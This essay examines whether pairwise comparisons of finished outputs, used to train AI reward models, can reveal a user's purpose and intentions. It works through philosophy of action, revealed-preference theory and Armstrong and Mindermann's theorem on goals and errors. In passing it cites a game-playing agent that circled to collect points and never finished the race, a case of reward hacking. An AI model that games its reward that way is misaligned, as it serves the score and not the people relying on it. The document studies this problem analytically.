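# Can Comparing Finished Results Reveal What a Person Intends?

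## What a comparison records and what an intention is

An outcome comparison is a judgment about which of two finished outputs is better, made without feedback on how either was produced. Companies that build AI assistants collect these judgments in bulk and train their models on them, sometimes to improve a model for everybody and sometimes to fit it to one person. Comparisons are practical because people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it, as Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on how the industry gathers such data. Researchers disagree, however, about how much the choice reveals about the goal behind the request.

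Suppose a user asks an assistant to "make this ten-page report shorter". The instruction is underspecified because it leaves out something the assistant needs to tell a good result from a bad one. Three results are possible, and how they rank depends on what the user wants the shorter report for.

| Output | Length | Costs | Rank for reading aloud in a short slot | Rank for letting a board decide |
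|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one page | left out | 1 | 3 |
| B | three pages | included | 2 | 1 |
| C | five pages | included | 3 | 2 |

A user's purpose, or goal, is what the user wants the output for. A user who has a few minutes to read the report aloud at a meeting, where nobody needs the figures, wants as few pages as possible. A user who will send it to a board for a decision needs it to include the costs, because the board cannot decide without them, and prefers the shorter of two versions that include them. A user with either purpose would choose B over C if shown only that pair.

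### How a choice becomes a score

The user makes the request. The judge, who may be the user or an annotator the company hires, sees the request and two responses and marks one as better. Lambert shows how much the interface varies. Anthropic's early research interface had the judge read a whole conversation and then rate the two replies on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so the judge had to favor one. The public site Chatbot Arena allowed a tie. ChatGPT has shown its own users two replies side by side during ordinary use. Almost everyone who trains on such data reduces each judgment to a pair, one response chosen and one rejected, which discards most of this detail.

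*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to various language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change and advised checking a recent source. The judge preferred the longer answer. Training uses only the question, the two answers and a mark showing which one the judge preferred. These do not show why the person asked, or whether the judge chose the longer answer for the name, the caveat or the fuller sentence.

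To turn a heap of such marks into something a machine can aim at, developers fit a reward model, a program that gives each output a score and predicts from the scores which output a judge will prefer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

P is the probability that a judge who sees both outputs picks A, r(A) and r(B) are their scores as answers to the same request, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A scores one point more than B, judges should pick A about 73 times in 100, and if it scores two points more, about 88 times. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C would fit the choices of judges who have the reading slot in mind. For judges who have the board in mind, the same three texts need different scores, such as 0, 2 and 1.

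Nobody observes the scores, so developers infer them from the choices. They start with a language model already trained on a large body of text and replace its last layer with a small component that outputs a single number. They then train this program on the comparisons. For each one, it computes the probability that its current scores assign to the judge's actual choice, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the judge chose A but the program scores A half a point below B, the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.38, and the penalty is 0.97. If training raises A's score to a full point above B's, the penalty falls to 0.31. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where the total penalty is smallest. Developers then train the assistant itself to produce outputs that score well, usually with a second penalty for straying too far from how it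 wrote before. An assistant that learned from judges with a reading slot in mind would learn to leave out the costs, even when writing for the board.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 predict exactly the same choices as 2, 1 and 0. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons make score differences identifiable, but not the scores themselves. Comparisons can therefore show that B beats C, but not whether B is any good. A user who finds all three versions useless can still pick the least bad, and the dataset will record that choice just as it would if all three were good.

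The other limit is that the formula is an assumption about people. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the data instead. Whatever the judges were thinking, a set of comparisons records how often one output beat another for each request and each pair of outputs. If A beat B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the entry for that pair is 0.73. Bradley-Terry adds the assumption that all these entries come from a single score for each output, which can be checked. If the odds are 2.7 to 1 for A over B and the same for B over C, they must be about 7.3 to 1 for A over C. If most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce the pattern. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then settles on the nearest pattern that scores can produce. So a well-fitted reward model is at best an accurate summary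 of which outputs win. It doesn't represent the purpose separately unless somebody wrote the purpose into the request. Otherwise, the purpose is part of what researchers call hidden context, which is anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't recorded with it.

### What an intention is

Most of the philosophy of intention goes back to Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which begins with three uses of the word. A person can intend to do something later, do one thing with the intention of bringing about another, or simply do something intentionally. The user in the example does all three. They intend to speak at Thursday's meeting, they ask for a shorter report with the intention of fitting the slot, and they type the request intentionally rather than by accident. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word just has three meanings, and philosophers still argue over which use explains the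 others.

Anscombe's test for whether an action is intentional is whether the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes this question from a request for evidence ("Why do you think they are serving fries?") and a request for a cause ("Why did the lights go out?"). The question doesn't apply if the person answers "I wasn't aware I was doing that", but it still applies if they answer "for no particular reason". If a judge is asked why they chose output A and answers "it fits in five minutes", they have given a reason. If they answer "I jumped and hit the button", they have given a cause and did not choose A intentionally, even though the dataset records that A won.

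The same action can be intentional under one description and not under another. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints a passage from the book in which a man may know that he is sawing a plank, but not that he is sawing oak, or sawing one of Smith's planks, or making a squeaky noise, though he is doing only one thing. In the best-known case, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source and has told him so. The people who live there run a murderous state, and the poisoner thinks better men will come to power once they are dead. The man's arm goes up and down, the pump clicks out a rhythm, and his shadow on a rockery looks like a face. There are several ways to describe what he is doing.

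A man moves his arm to pump water, pumps to fill the house supply, and fills it to poison the people inside. Each of these answers to "Why?" describes the same action more widely and gives the intention behind the action as previously described. The clicks and the shadow never appear in the series, though anyone watching could have reported them. Anscombe then supposes instead that the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. By Anscombe's test, this man does not poison the household intentionally, although Anscombe also asks whether people can settle what they intend just by saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) disagrees in part, holding that such a man poisons the household intentionally but without intending to. On either reading, the two men use the same pump, supply the same water and cause the same deaths,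 but differ in what they intend.

The same applies to the report. A user who picks A for the reading slot knows that it leaves out the costs and accepts the omission. Someone who wants the audience not to notice the costs also picks A, but does so because it leaves them out.

In a 1963 essay that opens the collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), Donald Davidson argued that for a reason to explain what a person did, the person must have a pro-attitude towards actions of some kind and believe that this action is of that kind. He called this attitude and belief together a primary reason. He used "pro-attitude" broadly, to cover moral principles, lifelong tastes and passing fancies. In his example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action, and wanting the light on explains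 why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler.

Davidson writes that it is no explanation of an action to say that it appealed to the person; "we must indicate what it was about the action that appealed." A comparison alone records only which result appealed more. A primary reason combines a want with a belief, so a choice depends on both. A user who wants the board to decide, and who thinks the board already has the costs on a separate sheet, will choose A. Someone who inferred from that choice that the user didn't care about the costs would be wrong because they had missed the belief. Davidson adds that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not act for that reason. So even a complete list of what a judge wants and believes would not show which of those wants caused the choice.

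Davidson originally hoped to explain intending in terms of acting with a reason, but he gave that up when he came to see intending as the more basic notion. Michael Bratman has developed this idea furthest. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues that people are planning creatures: they settle things in advance so that they can coordinate with their later selves and with others, and intentions are the pieces of those plans. Intentions therefore have to be consistent in a way that desires don't. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is no time for both, but he can't rationally intend both, because the two cannot belong to one workable plan. Similarly, a judge can like both the brevity of A and the thoroughness of C, and these preferences can decide a comparison even though they could not fit together in a plan.

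Bratman's main example is a pair of video games. A player who can use either hand plays both at once, aiming at a target in each. There is a reward for hitting either target, but the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both, and the player knows it. If the player hits target 1 through skill while trying to, the player hits it intentionally. But if the player also intended to hit target 1, then by symmetry the player intended to hit target 2 as well, knowing that the two intentions could not both succeed. That would be irrational, yet it is sensible to try for each target. Bratman concludes that the player intends something less, such as to try for each. So a person can do something intentionally without having intended to do it. In a comparison, a judge's deliberate choice of A is therefore weak evidence of a plan, and it does not show that the judge had ever intended a report without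 costs.

In a later book, Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. People decide on the end and some of the steps, then fill in the rest as they go. Intending differs from merely wanting because it involves commitment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the theory, an intention controls conduct, tends to persist without being reconsidered, and prompts further reasoning about means. Hugh McCann objects that the theory multiplies states that all look like intentions, and others doubt that its demand for consistency is a real requirement of reason. These disputes are about how planning relates to intentional action and to rationality. Hardly anyone denies that people make partial plans and expect helpers to keep to them, which is what matters for someone who delegates work to a machine. In this planning sense, an intention is a commitment to pursue a purpose,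 including the means the person accepts and the limits on them.

### What the choice could be evidence of

When a judge picks B over A, an observer might hope to learn any of three things, each harder to infer than the last. The first is a surface preference, a liking for some visible feature of the output, such as its length or tone, whatever purpose it serves. The judge may just like text that fills a few pages and has a table in it. The second is the purpose, for example that the report is going to a board. The third is the intention, which also includes everything the user has accepted or ruled out in pursuing that purpose. The user may be happy for the assistant to cut the section on the project's history, but may have decided that nobody rounds the figures and that the document, which is confidential, does not leave the company's computers.

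Some of those limits leave traces in the text, such as rounded figures, but the confidentiality limit leaves none. An assistant could have produced B by careful editing or by pasting the whole report into an outside website that summarises documents, and the three pages might be word for word the same. A judge who sees only finished outputs therefore cannot prefer one method to the other. Other kinds of feedback do cover how the work is done. Process supervision is feedback on each step of a piece of work, not only on the result. Plan-level feedback is approval, rejection or correction of a proposed course of action before the system carries it out. The system can also ask the user a clarifying question, before or during the work, about what the request left unsaid.

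Timing also matters, because the user has something in mind when typing the request but compares the outputs later. Suppose the user had not thought about the costs until seeing them in B, and then realised that the board would ask about them. The choice of B is sincere, but it reflects an attitude that did not exist when the user made the request. On Davidson's account, a pro-attitude a few seconds old explains an action as well as an old one does. On Bratman's, the difference matters, because a plan that was already guiding the user's week influences later conduct in a way that a reaction to two drafts may not. The comparison alone does not show whether the choice came from an earlier plan or a new reaction. Some users also have no settled purpose when they make the request.

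Finally, the judge may be somebody else. A hired annotator who compares A with B has the request "make this ten-page report shorter", two drafts, and the company's instructions, but not the user's reasons for wanting a shorter report. Lambert describes such instructions as the specification that really shapes the labels. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, contain pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists cultural context and time pressure among the other influences on such labels, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) mentions fatigue and the rater's expertise. An annotator asked Anscombe's question may honestly answer "because the guidelines favour complete answers" or "because I supposed it was for a manager". Either is a good reason, but it gives the annotator's intention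 in choosing, and the user's purpose comes in only as a guess. Lambert lists two open problems: whether labels made at work transfer to the people who end up using the model, and whether annotators follow the instructions or their own values.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six targets an AI system could try to match: a person's instructions, their intentions, their revealed preferences (those shown by their behaviour), the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. Instructions alone are a poor target. All three outputs obey the request for a shorter report, but so would the original with its last nine pages removed. Gabriel gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent went round in circles collecting points and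 never finished the race. Many researchers argue that the system should do what the person intends, but grasping intentions may require a full understanding of language and of the practices that give words their implied meaning. Revealed preferences have the advantage that data on them exist, but the data cover only choices people have actually faced. A user who never saw a two-page version with the costs has revealed no preference about it.

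An outcome comparison is a small piece of behaviour, so it is evidence of revealed preference. Developers who train an assistant on comparisons, hoping it will do what its users mean, need an argument for moving from revealed preferences to intentions. Gabriel thinks even complete success would not be enough, because intentions can be misinformed or harmful. He also infers from Bratman's idea of partial plans that a system that works fast may face choices for which a person's explicit intentions give only incomplete guidance. For example, the ten-page report might have an appendix. If the user has never considered whether it should stay, and nothing else in their plans bears on it, they do not yet have an intention about the appendix that a comparison could reveal.

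## The view that comparisons leave the intention undetermined

A sceptic can hold that comparisons of outcomes do not determine a user's intention, even when that intention is settled and however many comparisons a company collects. There are three separate arguments for this view, and they differ in how much they prove. The first is about the descriptions under which people choose, the second is about what people believe when they choose, and the third is a theorem about goals and errors.

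### The argument from descriptions

A judge compares output A, the one-page report without the costs, with output B, the three-page report with them, and picks B. B is the fuller report, the one with the costs, the one the board can use, and the one that looks like more work. In Anscombe's terms, the judge may have picked B under any one of these descriptions without considering the others. The dataset does not show which description mattered.

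The difference matters when the assistant does other work, such as shortening a contract. If the judge wanted "the fuller one", the assistant should keep as much of the contract as it can. If the judge wanted "the one the board can use", it should keep only what the reader has to decide about.

The argument is sound for a single choice, but a second comparison can distinguish between descriptions that the first could not. Two descriptions that fit the same text may lead to different choices between other texts. C is fuller than B and also includes the costs, so a judge who wants the fuller report will choose C, while a judge who wants the shortest report the board can use will choose B.

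This can work even with people who disguise their reasons. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) gives the example of a person who doesn't care much about a charity but would rather not look selfish. An experimenter offers three payments:

- a: $10 to the person, with probability 1/2
- b: $6 to the charity, for certain
- d: $24 to the charity, with probability 1/4

A person offered a or b can take a and pass for someone who enjoys a gamble. If offered a or d, the same person can take a again and pass for someone cautious. Each choice has an innocent explanation, but the two contradict each other. A gambler who cared equally about both recipients would take d over a, and a cautious person who did so would take b over a. An observer who sees both choices therefore has good reason to suspect selfishness. If all three payments are offered together, neither explanation justifies taking a, and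 the person may give it up to avoid looking selfish. In that case, a reward model that had learned only from the pairs would predict the choice wrongly, because it would rank a first.

People with different intentions can rank finished texts the same way. One user may want the board to decide well, while another only wants to be on record as having informed it. If both would rank every possible version of the report in the same order, comparing versions cannot show which intention a user has. An assistant that only writes reports would serve both users equally well, but one that also sends them might not, because the board needs the report before the meeting to decide well, whereas a user who only wants to be on record can send it an hour late.

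### The argument from belief

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to rebuild the theory of consumer choice without reference to what goes on in buyers' minds. If a shopper takes x when y was also on offer, the shopper has revealed that they like x at least as much as y. Economists have proved that if the shopper's choices are also consistent, so that having once taken x with y on offer they never take only y from a set that contains both, then the options can be completely ranked so that the shopper always takes one of the top-ranked options on offer. The resulting programme, revealed preference theory, still appeals to many economists. Training a reward model also derives a ranking from choices, though it allows for some noise.

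The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman is the most persistent critic of revealed-preference theory. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. The best-known example comes from his book chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo finds Juliet in the tomb and takes poison because he thinks she is dead, not knowing that she has drunk a potion that imitates death. He could still elope with her, so if choice defined preference, he would prefer death to eloping. In fact he would much rather elope, and he chooses death only because he falsely believes he can't. A test of consistency doesn't catch the error either, since Romeo will make no further choices that could conflict with this one. In *Revealed-Preference Theory*, Hausman (2011) concludes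 more generally that preferences are states of mind that determine choices only together with beliefs.

Hausman argues that economists cannot get by with "preference" as a technical term for whatever ranking a person's choices define, as a defender might propose. When Donald Trump won the presidency, shares in private prisons rose sharply because Hillary Clinton had proposed shutting those prisons down. To explain the rise, an economist has to mention what investors believed about the prisons and that investors prefer higher returns. But investors could only choose shares, since nobody ever offered them "higher returns" as an option.

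The same is true of a judge's purpose. The judge chooses between two texts, not between a board that decides well and one that decides badly. Only the judge's beliefs about what the board needs connect either text to the purpose.

Judges are unlikely to repeat Romeo's mistake of overlooking an option when both outputs are on the screen, but they can still be wrong about what the options contain. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, discusses a case in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would probably predict Sam's next meal badly. A judge who picks B because its incorrect cost figures look right makes the same kind of mistake as Sam. The judge wants correct figures, but training on this choice raises the score of a text with incorrect ones.

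Hausman's main target is the claim that preferences are nothing more than choices, which Romeo's case refutes. Choices may still be good evidence of preferences, and Hausman accepts that everyone infers preferences from behaviour together with assumptions about beliefs. Berneman, in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, quotes a passage in which Hausman goes further and allows that choice easily reveals preference if beliefs are taken as given. Johanna Thoma, who defends a version of revealed preference theory, would include the chooser's beliefs in the description of the options. All these positions are compatible with learning a purpose from comparisons, as long as the observer has some idea of what the judge believed.

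Berneman thinks Hausman concedes too much. An investor might prefer larger returns and believe that a soybean fund will return more than a mutual fund at the same risk, yet buy the mutual fund because of a slip or a strong emotion. An observer who knew the belief and saw the purchase would wrongly conclude that the investor prefers lower returns. Berneman says that a belief and a preference must also be "efficacious", meaning that they must produce the choice, and cites Davidson's point that a person can have a reason without acting because of it.

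Random errors do little harm in large datasets, since the Bradley-Terry formula already allows for judges picking the lower-scoring text some of the time. Errors in the same direction are more serious because they don't cancel out. Berneman points out that if we assume the investor made no error and treat the purchase as evidence of what the investor really believed, then observers could learn beliefs only from choices, and would have no independent knowledge of those beliefs to help them interpret the choices.

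### The theorem about goals and errors

If choices can be mistakes, an observer needs a way to tell mistakes from preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing behaviour alone is not enough to do this. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program infers a person's goals from their behaviour.

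In their model, a person passes through a series of states and takes one action in each. The policy, written π, is the complete list of what the person would do in every state. The reward function, R, gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and represents the person's goal. The planner, p, is a procedure that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all the person's skill at pursuing goals, together with every bias and blind spot. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if

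p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's policy π completely, which no real observer could. The observer can already predict everything the person will do, so further watching would add nothing. The observer must still split π into a goal and a way of pursuing it.

Their first result is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The short proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. Someone with this planner would behave the same way whatever their goal, so their behaviour can't rule out any goal.

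That planner looks like a trick, but another construction is harder to dismiss. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function the way p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

because the two minus signs cancel. If p always maximises the reward, −p always minimises it. A perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R therefore behave identically. The table shows this for the three versions of the report, using the earlier scores for a judge with the board in mind (0 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C).

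| Pair shown | Scores under R | Maximiser of R picks | Scores under −R | Minimiser of −R picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 and 2 | B | 0 and −2 | B |
| A and C | 0 and 1 | C | 0 and −1 | C |
| B and C | 2 and 1 | B | −2 and −1 | B |

The maximiser wants to help the board decide and chooses well, while the minimiser wants to keep the board from deciding but chooses so badly that they pick the more useful text every time. An assistant that mistook one for the other would work against its user. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage as regret, the gap between the best result the assistant could have achieved for the person's true goal and the result it did achieve. If the assistant cannot rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

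Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simpler explanation does not rule out the minimiser, though most people would find it absurd and expect simplicity to exclude it. They measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both takes only two minus signs, so the absurd explanation is about as short as the sensible one. Two other explanations are about as short as any compatible explanation can be. In one, the person wants nothing, and the planner just returns the policy π. In the other, the planner takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for what the person actually does and 0 for anything else, so the person wants only to do exactly what they do. Every compatible explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the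 policy itself, and these two are barely longer.

The sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to specify how biased the person is and where. This is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible explanation has to include a figure for each such effect. The proofs about the short explanations assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as negation are short. Otherwise someone could invent a language that abbreviates the true explanation to a single character. Penalizing programs that take long to run doesn't make the inference work either.

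The person with the reversed goal can still be rational, given what she believes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. If she wants money and goes by the odds on the cards, she calls because she expects to win. If she has the opposite goal, to flatter Bob by letting him win a big pot, and goes by his confidence, she calls because she expects to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in practice an observer could find out which goal she has by watching her in other circumstances, such as a hand where she knew Bob's cards. They add that anyone who judges other people's behaviour is already making large assumptions.

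Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions about which goals people are likely to have and what counts as being roughly rational. No amount of observation can supply them. One example is that people more often than not choose what serves their goals. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so the two infer that people must share such assumptions. They hope that a few of these assumptions, with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

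*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests one candidate assumption, which is that people are "resource rational". They make good use of limited time and limited ability to calculate, and many of their apparent errors come from saving effort. A hurried judge who goes by the first paragraph of each report fits this assumption, but a judge who carefully works out which text is best and then picks the other does not. The assumption also gives an observer reason to weigh choices more heavily when people thought about them for longer. The paper says only that this approach may avoid the problem.

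The theorem is about whole policies, whereas a comparison is one action in one state. In that respect comparisons are worse off, since any planner and reward function that fit everything a person does also fit the small part of it that consists of comparing texts. But no developer trains a reward model without an assumption about the planner, because the Bradley-Terry formula is one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the more general formula to which it belongs:

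P(c) is proportional to exp(β × U(c))

Here P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c, U(c) is how much good the person expects from it, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. With β = −1 the person leans towards the worse option, so the scores −U with β = −1 predict exactly the same choices as U with β = 1. Developers who use the Bradley-Terry formula therefore assume that judges lean towards the better output, and they cannot check this assumption from the comparisons. The assumption is surely right about most judges most of the time. But where judges err systematically, developers who rely on the formula count the error as part of what the judges want, and collecting more comparisons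 of the same kind only makes the estimate of the wrong score more precise.

The theorem also applies to asking users what they want, because answering a question is an action, and a user's answers belong to the policy as much as their choices do. Anyone who believes a user's statement that "the board needs the costs" is assuming that the user generally says what they mean. A sceptic who relies on the theorem alone must therefore doubt every way of finding out what anybody wants.

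### How alignment researchers use the case

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. Several of them have made the sceptic's case, usually to argue that preferences are the wrong thing to collect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept. Formally, a preference is an ordering of two options. It may stand for a tendency to choose one of them, for liking it more, or for a considered judgment in its favour, but it doesn't include the reasons. They contrast it with thick concepts such as honesty, beauty and health, which both describe and evaluate a thing. They argue that a system without the reasons is unlikely to extend a person's preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse.

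Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own model divides a decision into three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, then weighs the standards against each other as far as the situation allows, and finally decides. For example, a judge comparing versions of a report might rate each for brevity, completeness and tone, then give completeness more weight because a board is going to read it. The comparison records only the final decision. In principle a system could infer the standards from many decisions, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think decisions alone may carry too little information. They would also use what language models have learned about how people use evaluative words.

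They also object that researchers lump goals, desires and intentions together as "reward", although computer scientists have long had other ways to represent them, including Bratman's idea of an intention as a partial plan. This objection is easy to accept, since a single score for each finished report cannot represent a limit such as confidentiality.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that a single choice does not reveal the reasons behind it. They also offer a version of the argument from descriptions that applies to long records of behaviour. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, the natural explanation is that they like apples more than oranges, but the purchases are equally consistent with their valuing exactly this sequence and nothing else. Nobody would believe the second explanation, which is useless for predicting the next purchase. But an observer who rejects it relies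 on an assumption about what people's goals are like, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that such an assumption is necessary.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, that preference orderings mix things that people themselves distinguish. An ordering can reflect a considered value, but also an impulse, social pressure, an addiction or a passing fad. If someone puts their career before their relationships, the ordering is the same whether they are ambitious or giving in to what others expect. Economists have tried to filter the data, for instance by leaving out choices that people make under the influence of addiction. Edelman and colleagues point out that the filter requires a judgment about which influences distort a choice, and the ordering does not contain that judgment. An ordering also cannot easily show that someone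 looks after their health in order to be there for their children.

*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes "thick models of value", which would represent values in a structured form, together with the reasons that support them, and keep them separate from cravings and fashions. It describes this work as mostly theoretical so far, with few implementations. A footnote in the paper points out that there are infinitely many comparisons one could ask for, and that choosing among them takes a theory of what one is looking for. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher has to ask about particular conflicts, such as telling the truth when it would be kinder not to, or keeping a promise under pressure. Edelman and colleagues mean this as a criticism, because preferences were supposed to make such a theory unnecessary. But it also implies that a researcher who has the theory can learn something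 about a person's integrity from a few well-chosen comparisons, which is a weaker scepticism about comparisons than the complaint about mixed orderings suggests.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how common the step from preferences to values is. Starting from four influential papers, they collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them and kept the 94 that deal substantively with value alignment. Two annotators answered a list of questions about each paper. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences in place of values, and 87% use some form of utility maximisation, in which a system seeks the highest total score. Many use "values", "preferences" and "intentions" interchangeably.

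The sample leans towards this result, since three of the four starting papers have human preferences or human feedback in their titles. The annotators gave the same answer about 86% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences and 75% on whether it defines values, but only 53% on whether its idea of value is thin or thick. Even so, the main counts are large enough to show that researchers often take the step without arguing for it, though a survey of papers cannot establish whether the step is sound.

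### Evidence that falls short of proof

These arguments do not rule out comparisons as evidence about purpose. Even if comparisons cannot identify a purpose, they may count heavily against many of its rivals. Suppose an observer starts with three equally likely explanations of a judge's behaviour: the judge has the reading slot in mind, has the board in mind, or simply likes longer text, which is a surface preference. As before, the judge scores A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0 with the reading slot in mind, and at 0, 2 and 1 with the board in mind. A judge who simply likes longer text scores them at 0, 1 and 2. The judge then picks B over A, C over A, and B over C. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each choice under each explanation.

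| Explanation | B over A | C over A | B over C | Probability after all three choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading slot | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 3.5% |
| Board | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 70.5% |
| Likes longer text | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 26% |

The observer gets the last column by multiplying the three probabilities in each row and dividing each product by the sum of the products. The choices of B and C over A nearly eliminate the reading slot but leave the board and the liking for length exactly tied. The choice of B over C then favours the board by about 2.7 to 1. The calculation assumes that judges tend to choose the text they score higher, and that a judge with the board in mind knows the board doesn't have the costs. An observer needs these assumptions, according to the theorem and the argument from belief.

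The observer could add a row for a judge who wants to keep the board from deciding but reliably picks the wrong text for that purpose. This row would have the same three entries as the board's row, and the two would also match on any further comparison. If the observer initially thinks such a judge is a thousand times less likely than one who wants to help the board, the odds will still be a thousand to one after a million comparisons.

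## The view that a pattern of comparisons can reveal the intention

One choice between two reports reveals little about what the user wants the report for. Optimists about comparisons accept this and rely on a series of choices instead. Each possible purpose implies something about how a judge would choose between any two texts in any situation. If the texts and situations vary enough, most wrong guesses about the purpose will eventually predict a choice that the judge doesn't make.

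### Describing the options as the chooser sees them

The optimist first has to deal with the argument from belief, since a choice reveals nothing until the observer knows what the chooser thought the options were. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes this to the critics but argues that economists need to look into a person's mind only to describe the options. Once they have done that correctly, a preference can still be just a pattern of choices among those options. On this view, Sam in the wasabi case chose a spoonful of avocado cream.

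Beck sets out Thoma's two rules for describing options. The description has to fit what the person believes about each action and its consequences. It also has to include any feature the person perceives whose presence or absence would change the choice. In one of Thoma's examples, someone drinks coffee one day because it tastes better than tea, and drinks tea the next day to keep calm before an important meeting. An observer who describes the options as "coffee" and "tea" sees a change of preference. The change disappears if the descriptions include the occasion, as in "coffee on a quiet day" and "coffee before a meeting".

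Beck objects to the second rule, which says that a feature belongs in the description exactly when it changes the choice. The obvious reason to include such a feature is that the person cares about it, so an economist who follows the rule is already investigating motives, which revealed preference theory was supposed to make unnecessary. This is a good objection to the claim that preferences are nothing more than choices, but not to studying comparisons in order to find out a user's motives. The second rule is useful for that purpose because it suggests changing one feature, keeping the others fixed, and seeing whether the choice changes.

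Beck also points out that someone who watched the drinker only on days without a meeting would conclude that coffee always beats tea. Watching more of those days would only make them surer. A developer who collects comparisons only of reports meant for boards has the same problem. To find out why the costs matter, the developer also needs comparisons of reports for readers who don't need the costs.

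### The guest who leaves the largest slice

In Amartya Sen's best-known puzzle about varying the options, a dinner guest, out of politeness, never takes the largest slice of cake and takes the second largest instead. Offered a small slice and a medium one, the guest takes the small one. If the host adds a large slice, the guest takes the medium one. Dietrich and List (2013) point out in *Reason-Based Rationalization* that this behaviour violates a standard axiom of revealed preference theory, so the guest counts as irrational under that theory.

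Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, sets out the form that Sen's puzzles share. A person takes x when the options are x and y, but takes y when the options are x, y and z. This breaks the weakest of the usual consistency conditions, which says that whatever a person chooses from a larger set, they should also choose from a smaller set that still contains it. Yet the guest in Sen's puzzles who chooses this way is not confused. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something beyond the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

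Outcome comparisons work particularly poorly for this guest because they offer only two options at a time. In pairs, the guest takes the small slice over the medium, the small over the large, and the medium over the large. These choices are consistent, but as with the charity payments, a reward model trained on them would make a wrong prediction, here that the guest would take the small slice when offered all three. An observer would also conclude that the guest likes small slices, when the guest would like a big one and is being polite. Seeing the guest choose once from a plate of all three slices would correct this mistake, which more pairs of the same kind would not do.

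In *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) distinguish two ways the set of options can affect a choice. Sometimes the person's criterion refers to the set, as when a guest won't take the only apple on a tray. In other cases, the set gives the person information. In Luce and Raiffa's example, a restaurant customer orders fish when the menu lists only steak and fish, but switches to steak when the waiter mentions that frog's legs and snails are also available. The customer always wanted a well-cooked steak, and takes the frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen can cook one.

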